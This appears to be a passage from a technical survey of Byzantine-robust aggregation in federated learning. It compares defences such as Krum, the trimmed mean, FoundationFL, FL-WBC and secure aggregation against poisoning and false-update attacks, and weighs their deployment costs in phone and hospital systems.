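| Rule | Digits, false updates | Photographs, false updates | Digits, success of data poisoning |
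|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 62.4 | 57.2 | 76.7 |
| Median | 72.5 | 68.8 | 42.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1 | 61.8 | 69.2 |
| Krum | 58.4 | 60.2 | 29.1 |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2 | 64.6 | 32.5 |
| Bulyan | 56.4 | 63.0 | 27.8 |
| Geometric median (RFA) | 59.5 | 66.8 | 62.5 |
| Centred clipping | 66.8 | 61.9 | 74.1 |
| Norm clipping | 77.9 | 65.4 | 75.6 |
| DnC | 83.3 | 69.8 | 53.2 |
| FLTrust | 92.0 | 72.0 | 18.8 |

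The accuracy averages seem to cover eight attacks and one run without an attack, because the benchmark's tables agree only if they do. If so, accuracy under attack alone was somewhat lower, by about four points for mean aggregation on the digits dataset.

In the tests on digits, the plain mean did better than five of the robust rules. Most of the attacks send malicious updates that resemble honest ones, and averaging dilutes their effect, as it did in Baruch and colleagues' tests. The mean still offers no defence against very large vectors.

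The ranking also depends on the attacker's goal. Krum and Bulyan were among the weakest rules against false updates on digits, but they cut the success rate of data poisoning from 77% to below 30%. Centred clipping and norm clipping hardly reduced it, probably because they only shorten a poisoned update, while Krum and Bulyan can leave it out.

FLTrust did best in every column, but it had the advantage of clean server data from the same distribution as the clients' data.

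Accuracy fell sharply when clients' data differed. With one local step on digits, the median averaged 91.9% when clients had similar data and 52.3% when they didn't. FLTrust did best with different data, averaging about 80%, while the next best defences averaged about 66%. Extra local steps sometimes helped, as the theorem for robust FedAvg would suggest. With different data, they raised Multi-Krum's average from 46.0% to 71.5% on photographs, but only from 46.0% to 47.0% on digits.

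### Average and worst-case results

An average over attacks can make a rule look more robust than it is, because a real attacker would choose the attack that works best. The average also depends on how well the experimenters tuned each attack. In the benchmark, Baruch and colleagues' small shifts lowered average accuracy on photographs only to 70.1%, while random noise lowered it to 50.3%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the standard formula for the size of the shift, which gave values too small for this dataset.

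*ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library that deals with both problems. In each round, the library tries a range of sizes for an attack and uses the one that moves the rule's output furthest from the honest average. For each attack, it records the highest test accuracy the model reaches during training, then reports the lowest of these figures. This still gives the rule an advantage in one respect, because an operator without reliable test data could not identify the best model of the run.

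González and colleagues illustrate their ByzFL library with ten honest clients, whose data differed greatly from one another, and two Byzantine clients. The server clipped the updates, mixed each with its nearest neighbours, and then took the trimmed mean. The model did well against the tuned version of Baruch and colleagues' attack, but its performance dropped under the other two attacks. ByzFL makes such comparisons repeatable, but González and colleagues do not rank the rules.

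Comparing rules by average or worst-case accuracy can change which one looks best. *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues, 2025) tested Krum against seven attacks on digit classification, with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. Krum's accuracy was 89% or 90% under six attacks and 10% under the one designed for it, an average of 78%. The median averaged 84% and never fell below 77%.

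### Adding synthetic updates

Fang and colleagues argue that operators can keep the median and the trimmed mean if the server first adds updates of its own. Their method, FoundationFL, works as follows:

1. For each parameter, the server notes the largest and the smallest value that any client sent. These values form two vectors, $u_{\max}$ and $u_{\min}$.
2. It selects the client $i$ with the largest value of $\min\{\|u_i-u_{\max}\|,\|u_i-u_{\min}\|\}$, which is the client whose update is furthest from both extremes.
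3. It adds $n/2$ copies of that client's update to the $n$ real ones and takes the median or trimmed mean of them all.

The copies make the set of updates more uniform. In one attack on the digits model, the average variance of the updates was 3.39 with the plain median and 0.41 with FoundationFL.

The table shows percentage accuracy under an attack designed against the trimmed mean and the median, when 20% of clients are malicious. Fashion-MNIST contains small images of clothing, the activity data come from 30 people's smartphones, and the purchase data are shopping records.

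| Dataset | Clients | Mean, no attack | Trimmed mean | Trimmed mean with copies | Median | Median with copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 100 | 95 | 73 | 95 | 77 | 95 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100 | 82 | 53 | 81 | 65 | 82 |
| Activity | 30 | 95 | 74 | 92 | 84 | 91 |
| Purchases | 40 | 83 | 53 | 79 | 52 | 76 |

On digits, accuracy stayed at 88% or more even with 45% of clients malicious. On CIFAR-10, a backdoor succeeded on 96% of the targeted images under the trimmed mean and on 84% under the median. Adding the copies cut those rates to 1% or 2%.

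These are very good results, but they come from the method's designers, and the theory behind the method is weaker. The proof assumes that the server makes the synthetic updates from its own clean data, but in the tests the server copied a client's update. The threat model assumes that the attacker knows the aggregation rule and every client's update but not the synthetic updates. The server computes the synthetic updates from the clients' updates by a fixed formula, so such an attacker could compute them too.

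The selection step can also favour the wrong client. In the earlier example with ten clients, six honest clients send −2, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 2, four attackers send −100, and the plain median is −0.5. The extremes are 2 and −100, and the update furthest from both is −2, the honest value closest to the attack. After the server adds five copies of it, the median is −2, which is further than −0.5 from the honest average of 1. A model with many parameters may be less vulnerable, but an attacker can still influence the selection by setting the extremes.

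An operator who uses FoundationFL still has to replace the plain mean with a robust aggregation rule. When Fang and colleagues added the copies but used the plain mean, random noise from the attackers reduced accuracy on digits to 13%. The server still has to sort the clients' values for each parameter and see every individual update.

### What the simulations resemble

Most of these experiments simulate 20 to 100 clients, all of which take part in every round. In many of them, a fifth or more of the clients are malicious. The simulated populations are far smaller than a phone system and larger than most hospital consortia, the two main uses of federated learning.

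Fang and colleagues also ran a test on what they described as a production system, with 1,000 clients, of which the server sampled 30% per round. With 200 malicious clients, FoundationFL again matched the accuracy that plain averaging reaches without attackers. But few operators of a phone service would expect an attacker to control a fifth of their users' devices.

The data also limit what the tests can show. Digits and small photographs are easy to score, and experimenters create differences between clients by dividing the classes unevenly among them. People's typing differs in vocabulary, language and habits, and a keyboard operator has no standard test set for it. Benchmarks are useful for finding weaknesses, such as Krum's failure under a targeted attack, but the accuracy a rule preserves on digits is a poor estimate of the accuracy it would preserve in a keyboard.

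### The case that phone systems are hard to damage

In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argue that research on robust aggregation has assumed far too many attackers. The researchers, two of whom worked at Google, say the company's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations. An attacker with 25% of the clients, a common assumption in the literature, would therefore control 250 million phones.

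An attacker who only poisons data might realistically control up to 0.1% of devices. An attacker who sends false updates has to break into the devices' software, and might control up to 0.01%. These limits come from surveys and discussions among experts, not from measurements.

| Share of clients | Phones out of 1 million | Phones out of 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
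| 25% | 250,000 | 250,000,000 |

Even the small shares mean many phones in a large system. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a phone costs about $25, so 100,000 would cost $2.5 million before any work on the software. The attacker would also have to avoid anti-malware checks and keep the malicious code compatible with an app that changes often. The researchers point out that a team able to do this could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud. An insider at the app's developer might compromise a larger share of phones, but would probably also control the server, and no aggregation rule protects against a compromised server.

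However, the price depends heavily on the number of users. For an app with a million users, 0.01% is 100 phones, which would cost $2,500.

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested the argument on handwritten characters (FEMNIST) with 34,000 simulated clients, on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 and on purchase data with 5,000. The server sampled 25 or 50 clients per round. The introduction to their paper gives these accuracies for the plain mean, in per cent:

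| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | False updates, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchases | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

The figures don't fully support their conclusion that even undefended averaging is highly robust in practice. They say elsewhere in the paper that a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% would matter commercially, and two of the drops in the last column are larger than that. The results section also gives different numbers for FEMNIST, with a loss of about 5 points from data poisoning and 2 from false updates. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client, so the experiment can only have represented that share indirectly.

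A more serious problem is how they measure damage. They compare the best accuracy the model reaches at any point in training, with and without the attack. They also acknowledge that under the plain mean, a single selected attacker stops all further learning. The accuracies for false updates therefore largely describe the model before the server first selected an attacker. With 50 clients per round and 0.01% of them malicious, this takes 200 rounds on average, and the chance that it happens at least once in 500 rounds is

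$$1-0.9999^{\,50\times500}\approx 92\%.$$

An operator who kept earlier versions of the model could restore a good one, but could not safely continue training with the same aggregation rule.

Real systems also sample more clients, and sampling protects the plain mean only when each round includes few clients and training is short. If the server selects 300 phones per round, at least one is malicious in about 3% of rounds. With 5,000 phones, the upper end of the range Shejwalkar and colleagues cite, this rises to 39%.

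Their evidence for simple defences is much stronger. They tested Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean and norm clipping, and all three lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on every dataset with up to 1% of clients compromised. They did not attack Krum because it reached only 46.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 even without an attack, compared with 86.6% for the mean.

The tests also used stronger attacks designed for them. In one, the attacker trains the model to increase its error, then tries different lengths for the resulting update and sends the one that moves the server's output furthest. When 0.1% of clients sent such updates over 5,000 rounds, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean lost no accuracy, and norm clipping lost less than five points. On FEMNIST with 10% of clients compromised, the trimmed mean did worse than norm clipping. For a large phone system with few attackers, these tests give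 little reason to choose a more elaborate rule over the simplest one.

### Where the argument is weaker

The production study by Shejwalkar and colleagues tested data poisoning as well as false updates, with attackers controlling up to 10% of clients. Zhang and colleagues are therefore inaccurate when they object that it covers only false updates from small groups of attackers. Better objections concern the settings in which an attacker can obtain a large share of clients.

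One of these is a small consortium. If one of ten hospitals is corrupt, 10% of the clients are Byzantine, a thousand times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues allow for false updates from phones. They rule out this attack without testing it, arguing that institutions sign contracts and maintain their software professionally, and that an attacker would have to remain inside their systems for a long time. In their experiments on institutions, a small share of the customers or patients supplied poisoned data, and plain averaging was unaffected. That result does not show how averaging would perform if an institution's own server sent false updates.

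Whether an attacker needs a long intrusion depends on the aim. Subtle damage takes many rounds, but a single enormous vector can ruin a plain average at once, and a software fault could produce such a vector without any attacker. Contracts make deliberate sabotage less likely but don't prevent faults. A simple limit on vector length would stop this kind of failure, whereas in Malkani's hospital tests, robust rules gave little protection against subtler attacks on the heart data.

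An attacker can also control a large share of clients by registering fake ones. Fang and colleagues' threat model includes both fake clients and compromised phones. An attacker who can register software that imitates a phone does not pay $25 for each one. In a system with a million real phones, 250,000 fake ones would make up a fifth of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems keep fake clients out, and say that a company facing millions of fake accounts should fix its device checks before it deploys federated learning. They cite a 2019 CNN report that Facebook had shut down 5.4 billion fake accounts that year, which shows how cheap accounts can be when they aren't tied to a device. The low shares in their study are therefore realistic only for a system with effective device checks.

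Attacks have also improved. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, describe an attack on client momentum. The attacker estimates the direction of the honest momentum and sends a vector at an angle to it instead of directly against it. This deviation is harder to notice but adds up over many rounds. Their own attack, Trapsetter, steers training towards a model that performs badly even though its parameters are close to the correct ones. They report that it does 5% to 15% more damage than earlier attacks, and conclude that every existing defence has some weakness.

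Yue and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to all clients' data, which is far more than a phone botnet would have. Even a stronger attack has no effect in a round without an attacker, so if the shares in the production study are right, attackers could rarely use Trapsetter in a large phone system. It matters more for a consortium in which the same corrupt member takes part in every round, or for a service that admits fake clients.

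Records of real attacks could show which assumptions are right, but neither the production study nor the later benchmarks describe an attack on a deployed federated system. Both sides rely on simulations and cost estimates. This lack of records is weak evidence of safety, because a modest attack may go unnoticed. As Shejwalkar and colleagues point out, a company whose model reaches 80% accuracy cannot know that it would have reached 85% without the attack. Systems that delete individual updates for privacy, or never see them, also can't check them later to find the client responsible.

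## What changing the learning algorithm costs in a running system

If attacks on phone systems are as rare as Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate, an operator who installs a robust rule accepts its drawbacks in every round but needs its protection in very few. Some researchers conclude that operators should keep the averaging step unchanged. Han, Buyukates and colleagues (2023), in *Kick Bad Guys Out!*, complain that existing defences "introduce distortions by modifying aggregation functions" and may lower accuracy in every round, even though attacks seldom happen. Mahdavi, Zamanifar and Aghapour (2026), in *TinyGuard*, propose a filter that works "without modifying the underlying optimization procedure". *Cellular Traffic Prediction via Byzantine-robust Asynchronous Federated Learning* (2025) objects that Krum, the geometric median and centred clipping need too much computing and training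 time at large scale.

The argument is that a robust rule alters the learning algorithm, so engineers must rebuild, retune and revalidate whatever depends on the altered part, which takes more work than a defence outside the algorithm. Han and colleagues stress lost accuracy, and Mahdavi and colleagues stress computing time. For a system that already runs on millions of phones, the rebuilding could easily be a bigger burden than either.

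### Filters change the result too

It is hard to say which defences alter the algorithm. Han and colleagues list RFA, the geometric median method, as modifying the aggregation, but not Krum, presumably because Krum only selects one of the updates. But that update can be far from the FedAvg result.

TinyGuard summarises each update in a few statistics, such as its length and each layer's share of that length. It removes clients whose summaries are far from the median summary and averages the remaining updates. Multi-Krum also removes some updates and averages the rest, so mathematically the two are the same kind of function.

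When nobody attacks, TinyGuard behaves identically to FedAvg only in rounds where it removes no one, though Mahdavi and colleagues say the two are identical whenever there is no attack. TinyGuard removes any client whose distance exceeds the median by more than $\lambda$ times the median absolute deviation, with $\lambda$ typically between 2 and 3. If honest clients' distances were normally distributed, it would remove about 27 of 300 honest clients per round at $\lambda=2$ and about six at $\lambda=3$.

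The parts of a running system that engineers have to change are therefore a better guide to cost than the label "outside the algorithm".

### How deep the change goes

The least invasive change affects only how the server combines the updates it receives. A more invasive change requires the server to store something new, such as a clean dataset or a vector from the previous round. Still more invasive changes modify the code that runs on clients, or change the protocol so that clients and the server must exchange more messages per round.

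The table sorts the main defences this way. The memory column assumes 1,000 clients and a model with 100 million parameters of four bytes each, so one update takes 0.4 GB.

| Defence | Memory for updates | New server state or data | New client code | Extra exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (FedAvg) | 0.4 GB | None | No | No |
| Trimmed mean, 10 values at each end | 8.4 GB | None | No | No |
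| Coordinate-wise median | 400 GB | None | No | No |
| Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan | 400 GB | None | No | No |
| Geometric median, server keeps the updates | 400 GB | None | No | No |
| Geometric median, clients resend | 0.8 GB | None | Yes | One per Weiszfeld step |
| Centred clipping, one pass | 0.8 GB | Last round's output | Only for momentum | No |
| FLTrust | 0.8 GB | Clean data, and training on the server | No | No |
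| Client momentum | As for the rule it supports | None | Yes, with storage between rounds | No |
| FL-WBC | 0.4 GB | None | Yes | No |
| FedLAW | 400 GB | Weight for each client | Yes | Second exchange for each model update |

Most of the classical robust aggregation rules require changes only to the server. How difficult they are to deploy depends on how the server is built, and production servers are built to sum client updates.

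### What a server built for sums can do

Bonawitz and colleagues, in their 2019 account of Google's federated learning system for Android, observe that training and evaluation need only sums. The server can therefore add each update to a running total as it arrives and then discard it, so 1,000 updates take no more memory than one. It can also divide the work among several processes called aggregators. In Google's design, each aggregator adds up the updates from its own phones, and a master aggregator adds the subtotals. If one aggregator crashes, the round loses only the phones connected to it.

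The median of several groups' medians can differ from the median of all the values. Suppose nine clients report to three aggregators, three each, and five honest clients send 0 while four attackers send 1. The median of all nine values is 0. But if two attackers report to one aggregator and two to another, those aggregators pass on 1, the third passes on 0, and the median of the three is 1. The four attackers have changed the result, which they couldn't do if the median were taken over all nine values at once.

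A server that computes the exact median therefore normally holds every update until the last one arrives. This takes the 400 GB shown in the table, compared with 0.4 GB for the running sum. It also keeps individual updates, which engineers treat as sensitive, in memory for the whole round.

The example is larger than most phone systems. The next-word model that Bonawitz and colleagues describe for Google's keyboard had about 1.4 million parameters, so 300 updates take only 1.7 GB, which fits on a laptop. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports that systems like Google's could still reliably train only models with millions of parameters. But Google's 2019 server had to handle updates of up to tens of megabytes and rounds with up to tens of thousands of phones. Ten thousand updates of 40 megabytes again total 400 GB.

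Engineers could reduce the memory in several ways. For the trimmed mean, the server needs to store only the ten highest and ten lowest values so far for each parameter. Once a value is in neither list, the server adds it to a running sum. This gives exactly the same answer as sorting everything, takes as much memory as 21 updates, and still works across a tree of aggregators, because they can merge their lists. For an approximate median, each aggregator can divide the plausible range into 32 intervals and count how many clients fall into each. Aggregators can add these counts together just as they add sums, and at two bytes per count they need 6.4 GB. However, someone has to choose the intervals, and their width limits the accuracy of the median.

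The server can instead split the model across machines. A hundred machines could each take one million parameters from all 1,000 clients and hold 4 GB. This also works for Krum, because the squared distances over separate blocks of parameters add up to the squared distance over the whole model. But every update must be sent in pieces to a hundred machines, whereas Google's server sends each phone to one aggregator. If a machine fails, the server loses that block of every client's update.

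Some robust rules work with a running sum without any of this. In one pass of centred clipping, the server shortens each client's difference from the previous output $v$ and adds up the results. It already has $v$ when the round starts, so it can process each update on arrival. In FLTrust, once the server has trained on its clean data, it can score and rescale each update separately, keeping running totals of the weighted updates and of the weights. Both rules change the learning algorithm, but neither needs the 400 GB.

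TinyGuard leaves FedAvg in place but still needs extra memory on the server. The server can't tell which summaries are unusual until it has all of them, so it must either hold the updates in the meantime or ask the clients to send them again. The need for extra memory comes from comparing clients with one another before averaging, whether the method is called a filter or an aggregation rule.

### Computing time

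Krum with 1,000 clients compares 499,500 pairs of updates per round. For a model with 100 million parameters, each comparison takes about 300 million elementary operations, for a total of $1.5\times10^{14}$. This would take 15 seconds on a processor that performs ten trillion operations per second and 25 minutes on one that performs a hundred billion. Bonawitz and colleagues report that a whole round for their keyboard model takes two or three minutes, far less than those 25 minutes. But with that model and 300 phones, the slower processor would finish the comparisons in about two seconds.

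Some robust rules take much less computing time than Krum, which compares every pair of clients, but critics often treat them all as equally slow. Mahdavi and colleagues give the median and the trimmed mean a running time of order $n^2d$, but neither rule compares pairs of clients. Both can be computed by sorting, which for 1,000 clients takes roughly 10,000 comparisons per parameter, about a fiftieth of Krum's work. *Cellular Traffic Prediction via Byzantine-robust Asynchronous Federated Learning* includes centred clipping among the slow rules, although one pass takes time of order $nd$, the same as adding up the updates.

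Spectral filters need memory of order $d^2$ only if they build the full covariance matrix. Huang and colleagues call the filters impractical in high dimensions because of this requirement, but it doesn't apply to versions that use inner products between client updates. An operator should check which version a memory estimate refers to before ruling out the method.

### Code on the phones

Changing the client is slower, because the operator doesn't control when phones update their software. Bonawitz and colleagues reported that some phones ran training software many months older than the version their engineers used. About every three months they met an incompatible change that they could fix by rewriting the training instructions automatically, and slightly less often they met one that needed a complicated workaround. Five years later, Daly and colleagues described training across phones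 as "often possible but seldom easy", and gave differing software versions as one reason.

Some changes to client training don't need a new app, though. Google's server sends each phone a plan containing the computation to run, instructions for selecting data, and the number of passes to make over that data. A separate part of the plan holds the server's aggregation logic. Engineers can change the arithmetic of local training by sending a new plan, if the software already on the phones supports every operation in it.

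Client momentum is harder to deliver this way because each phone must store a vector as large as the model between rounds. Google's software deletes its temporary files after a phone reports its update, so engineers would have to add persistent storage and wait for enough phones to install the new version. The storage would also be of little use on phones that rarely return for another round.

### FL-WBC

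In *FL-WBC* ("white blood cell for federated learning"), Sun, Li and colleagues (2021) also changed local training, but their aim was to remove the effects of an attack that had already got past the server. They had noticed that a model that learned a false label in one round could keep it for many more, even when every later client was honest.

Their explanation starts with the difference $\delta_t$ between the model that training would have produced without the attack and the model it did produce. If no attacker takes part after that, the difference changes roughly as

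$$\delta_t \approx \Big[\sum_i \lambda_i\prod_{j=0}^{K-1}(I-\eta H_{i,j})\Big]\,\delta_{t-1}.$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is client $i$'s weight in the average, $K$ is the number of local steps, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $I$ is the identity matrix. $H_{i,j}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of client $i$'s loss at local step $j$, which measures how strongly the loss curves in each direction.

With a learning rate of 0.01 and a curvature of 1 along $\delta$, each step removes 1% of the difference, and 37% remains after 100 steps. With a curvature of zero, the honest clients' loss is flat in that direction, so training on their data removes none of the difference. Large networks have many such directions. Sun and colleagues found that more than 60% of the entries in the curvature matrices were zero in most training steps.

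FL-WBC adds noise to the parameters that look flat:

1. The client takes an ordinary training step.
2. For each parameter, it draws a random number from a Laplace distribution with standard deviation $s$.
3. It estimates how much the parameter's gradient has changed since the previous step. If the change is smaller in size than the random number, it adds the random number, multiplied by the learning rate, to the parameter.

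FL-WBC requires the client to store two earlier versions of its local model, but only during training. A server could therefore probably send the method to clients in a plan of the kind Google uses, without a new app.

Sun and colleagues tested FL-WBC on small images of clothing and on CIFAR-10, with 100 devices and ten per round. About a tenth of the rounds were under attack, and in those rounds five of the ten devices were malicious. With one falsely labelled image, FL-WBC removed the effect of the attack within one round when devices had similar data and within five when their data differed, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than 5%. Removing the effect within two rounds when data differed lowered accuracy by up to 15%. The median alone did not remove the effect, but combined with FL-WBC at $s=0.4$ it did so within one to five rounds and lowered accuracy by up to 7%.

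The median cannot withstand five attackers out of ten even in theory, so its failure there is expected. These tests show that FL-WBC can help after a robust rule has been overwhelmed, but they provide little evidence on whether it is worth using when attackers are a small minority.

The noise also slows training. In the convergence theorem, which assumes a strongly convex loss and a decreasing learning rate, the noise adds $s^2$ to the variance of the honest gradients. The extra error shrinks as training continues, but it is present in every round, with or without an attack. The operator also has one more setting to tune, and phones that don't run the new instructions don't help to repair the model.

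### Accuracy when nobody attacks

Han and colleagues have better support for their claim that robust rules penalise honest clients throughout training. How much this matters depends on how often attacks happen, and the CIFAR-10 tests by Chen and colleagues allow a rough calculation. When their 16 clients had similar data, trimming the four highest and four lowest values lowered accuracy by 2.3 points without an attack and raised it by 65.8 points when four clients sent random noise. Trimming therefore improves average accuracy if more than about 3% of training runs come under such an attack. When clients had very different data, trimming lowered accuracy by 17.1 points without an attack and raised it by 44.6 points under attack, so the break-even point rises to 28%.

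An operator who notices a ruined model and restores an earlier version loses less from an attack than is assumed in these figures, so the break-even points are higher for that operator, though they would be lower for damage that nobody notices. In both cases, a consortium whose members hold very different data needs a much stronger reason to install the trimmed mean than one whose members hold similar data.

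### Retuning

Changing the aggregation rule changes the length of the combined update, so the old step size no longer fits. Suppose the true average update has length 1 and each honest client adds independent noise of length 10. The mean of 300 clients has a length of about 1.15, because most of the noise cancels. Krum outputs a single client's update, which has a length of about 10. With the old step size, the server would move the model nearly nine times as far per round, mostly in random directions.

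Daly and colleagues note that the common variants of FedAvg treat the combined update as a gradient and pass it to a second optimiser on the server. Some of these optimisers adapt their step size automatically, which would offset part of the change in the update's length. They can't restore the accuracy of its direction, so the engineers would probably also need smaller steps and more rounds.

Training the keyboard model on phones took 3,000 rounds over five days and used 600 million sentences from 1.5 million users. Testing three step sizes with each of three guesses at $f$, which is dangerous to underestimate, would take nine runs, or 45 days if they ran one after another. Google's server can alternate between tasks, so the runs could overlap, but they would compete for the same phones.

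Engineers can do some of this in simulation. Bonawitz and colleagues describe using substitute data, such as Wikipedia text in place of typed messages, to explore settings before training on phones. This may be good enough for a step size, but it is much less reliable for a robust rule, whose accuracy depends on how much real users differ. Wikipedia articles spread over simulated phones won't differ in the same way.

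### Testing and validation

Google's server accepts a new training task only if its code has passed peer review and its tests pass in simulation. The task must also stay within safe limits on computing and memory, and its tests must pass on every version of the phone software it claims to support. After training, engineers compare the new model with the old one in live experiments on users. These checks apply to every new task, even one that changes only a layer of the network, so the work of passing them isn't specific to robust rules.

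Fields such as medicine also need evidence that the new model is safe. A hospital consortium that already uses a model for diagnosis would want this evidence before doctors rely on the replacement, and a regulator may require it. The same applies when the consortium retrains its model with plain averaging, so only part of the work of gathering this evidence is due to the robust rule.

The extra work is testing the model separately at each hospital, which is necessary because Malkani found that changing the aggregation rule can help some hospitals and harm others. A consortium has to repeat this testing if it switches rules after validating its first model.

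### Apple's, Meta's and Google's later designs

Unlike Google's 2019 design, the Apple system described in *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* stores individual updates centrally, so it could compute a median or run Krum without any change to the phones.

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's system, Papaya, in which phones compute their updates independently and the server works each one into the model with a weight, without waiting for a fixed group of phones. This keeps more phones busy, but a median needs a definite set of updates to compare. Engineers could collect the updates in batches and take the median of each batch. Some updates in a batch would then come from older versions of the model than others, and these extra differences would make malicious updates harder to distinguish from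 honest ones.

Papaya combines updates inside a trusted execution environment, hardware that shields a program from the server's operator and can prove which program it is running. Code inside it could compare individual updates without revealing them to the operator.

Daly and colleagues describe a later Google redesign, now used to train models for the company's keyboard, in which phones no longer compute updates. They upload encrypted training examples, and a Python program running in trusted hardware on the server does all the training. Adding momentum, clipping or local noise would mean changing only this program, without waiting for phones to install new software.

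The redesign also prevents the main attack that robust aggregation rules were invented to stop, in which a malicious phone sends an arbitrary vector as its update. The server now computes the update itself, but a phone can still poison the training data by uploading false examples.

Changing the aggregation rule could still mean collecting the data again. Before a phone uploads anything, it checks a public log for the exact programs that may read its data. A program that takes the median is different from one that takes the mean, so the log must list it before the phones upload. Engineers could avoid a second collection by writing both rules into one program from the start and choosing between them with a setting, which the program may read while it runs.

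Averaging is also easier in the new system, which has a built-in mean whose computation the main machine can divide among many others. Code that doesn't use such built-in operations runs entirely on the main machine, so a median written in ordinary Python would require collecting every update there. To avoid this, engineers would have to write the median using operations that the system can distribute.

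Privacy proofs also depend on summing the updates. Daly and colleagues reported that Google had launched more than thirty keyboard models with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what a model can reveal about any one user. The server enforces this limit by adding noise to the combined updates. The amount of noise needed depends on how much one user can change the result, so a different aggregation rule needs its own privacy analysis.

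### When the change is small

A consortium of ten hospitals has few of these problems. Even with 100 million parameters, ten updates take 4 GB, and Krum has only 45 pairs to compare. The hospitals can agree on a date to install new software. If they don't use secure aggregation, their server already sees every update.

For some operators, the programming may take an afternoon. In Propeller, a small framework, users can switch from the weighted average to the median by editing one file on the server, according to its documentation, *Byzantine-Robust Aggregation*. ByzFL, the library by González and colleagues, includes the trimmed mean, Multi-Krum, the geometric median and several other rules, and lets users set the number of attackers. In larger frameworks such as Flower and NVIDIA FLARE, the aggregation rule is a replaceable part of the server. An operator whose framework already includes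 the right rule may only have to select it.

This is a serious objection to the claim that installing a robust rule takes a lot of work, but a weaker one to the claim that choosing and testing a rule does. González and colleagues note that Flower, TensorFlow Federated, FedML and PySyft don't come with simulated Byzantine attacks or systematic tests of robust rules. An operator can therefore turn on a rule in one of these frameworks without learning whether it works on the consortium's data.

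Switching to a robust aggregation rule may not protect the model. In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, four companies train a model together. When two of them separately reversed their updates and multiplied them by ten, half of the robust rules failed. No rule can guarantee anything against two attackers out of four, but an operator would not learn that from a configuration file.

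### Nobody seems to have measured the total

Researchers have timed aggregation rules, counted messages, and compared accuracy with and without attackers. But no one appears to have measured the total cost for a deployed system, including engineers' time, extra training runs and validation, for either robust rules or competing filters. The claim that a robust rule costs more than a defence outside the learning algorithm is therefore an estimate, and it is plausible mainly for phone systems that hide individual updates or depend on adding them up as they arrive.

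An operator could run one trial to measure much of what it takes to change the learning algorithm. Two teams would each add protection to a copy of the same working system, one with a trimmed mean and the other with a filter in front of FedAvg. Each team would record its hours, its computing use and the number of training runs before its model was ready for release. The filter team would have to tune its threshold on real clients, just as the trimmed-mean team would have to choose how many values to trim.

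## Robust rules under secure aggregation and differential privacy

A trimmed mean and a filter placed in front of FedAvg both require the server to see every client's update. Secure aggregation shows the server only the total, which isn't enough to compute a robust estimate. Updates of 1, 1 and 1 have the same total as updates of 0, 0 and 3, but the median is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Researchers have found several ways to combine robust rules with secure aggregation, which differ in whom the clients must trust and in how much traffic and computation they add.

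### How masks hide everything but the total

Suppose clients A, B and C have updates of 4, 7 and 2, and all arithmetic is modulo 100, so only the last two digits count. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number that the server doesn't know: 31 for A and B, 58 for A and C, and 90 for B and C. One client in each pair adds the number to its update and the other subtracts it.

| Client | Update | Masks | Message to the server |
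|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +31 + 58 | 93 |
| B | 7 | −31 + 90 | 66 |
| C | 2 | −58 − 90 | 54 |
| Total | 13 | 0 | 213, or 13 modulo 100 |

The server learns only the total. Any three updates that add up to 13 could have produced the same three messages with suitable masks. For example, updates of 10, 1 and 2 would have produced them if the masks had been 31, 52 and 96. All masks are equally likely, so the server can't tell from the messages which set of updates the clients sent. In a real system, clients first round their parameters to whole numbers and mask each parameter separately.

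The masks hide a Byzantine client's update just as well. If C changes its update from 2 to 52, its message changes from 54 to 4, which looks equally random, and the total rises to 63. In their 2016 paper on secure aggregation, Bonawitz and colleagues assume that every client follows the protocol and only the server may misbehave.

If phone C disconnects before sending its message, the messages from A and B add up to 59, which still includes the two masks they share with C. To allow for this, each client splits the secrets behind its masks into pieces beforehand and distributes them among the clients. Any group of more than half the clients can reconstruct the secrets, while a smaller group learns nothing about them. The server can then calculate that C's masks contributed 148 and subtract this modulo 100 to get 11, the total for A and B. But if C's message was only late, the server could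 now unmask that too. Each client therefore adds another mask of its own, and the other clients help the server remove either this mask or the shared ones, but never both.

This protection adds little overhead. Clients exchange short seeds and expand them into long masks with a random number generator. With 1,024 clients and about a million 16-bit parameters, each client sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without masks. According to *Flamingo* (2023), adding random numbers is the most efficient way to encrypt a long vector, and the server only does the addition it would do anyway. The number of pairs grows quickly with more clients, but *DisAgg* (2026) reports that a later version, which pairs each client with only a few others, cuts the server's overhead for $n$ clients from order $n^2$ to order $n\log n$.

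### Computing distances on secret shares

Multi-party computation lets several parties compute a function of their private inputs without revealing them. One common form uses secret shares like the pieces described above. To share the number 4, a client picks a random line that equals 4 at $x=0$, such as $4+3x$, and gives three parties the line's values at $x=1$, 2 and 3, which are 7, 10 and 13. Any two parties can reconstruct the line and recover the 4, but one alone learns nothing about it. If another client shares 7 with the line $7+5x$, the parties receive 12, 17 and 22. Each party adds its two shares, which gives 19, 27 and 35. These sums lie on the line $11+8x$, so the parties hold shares of the total, 11.

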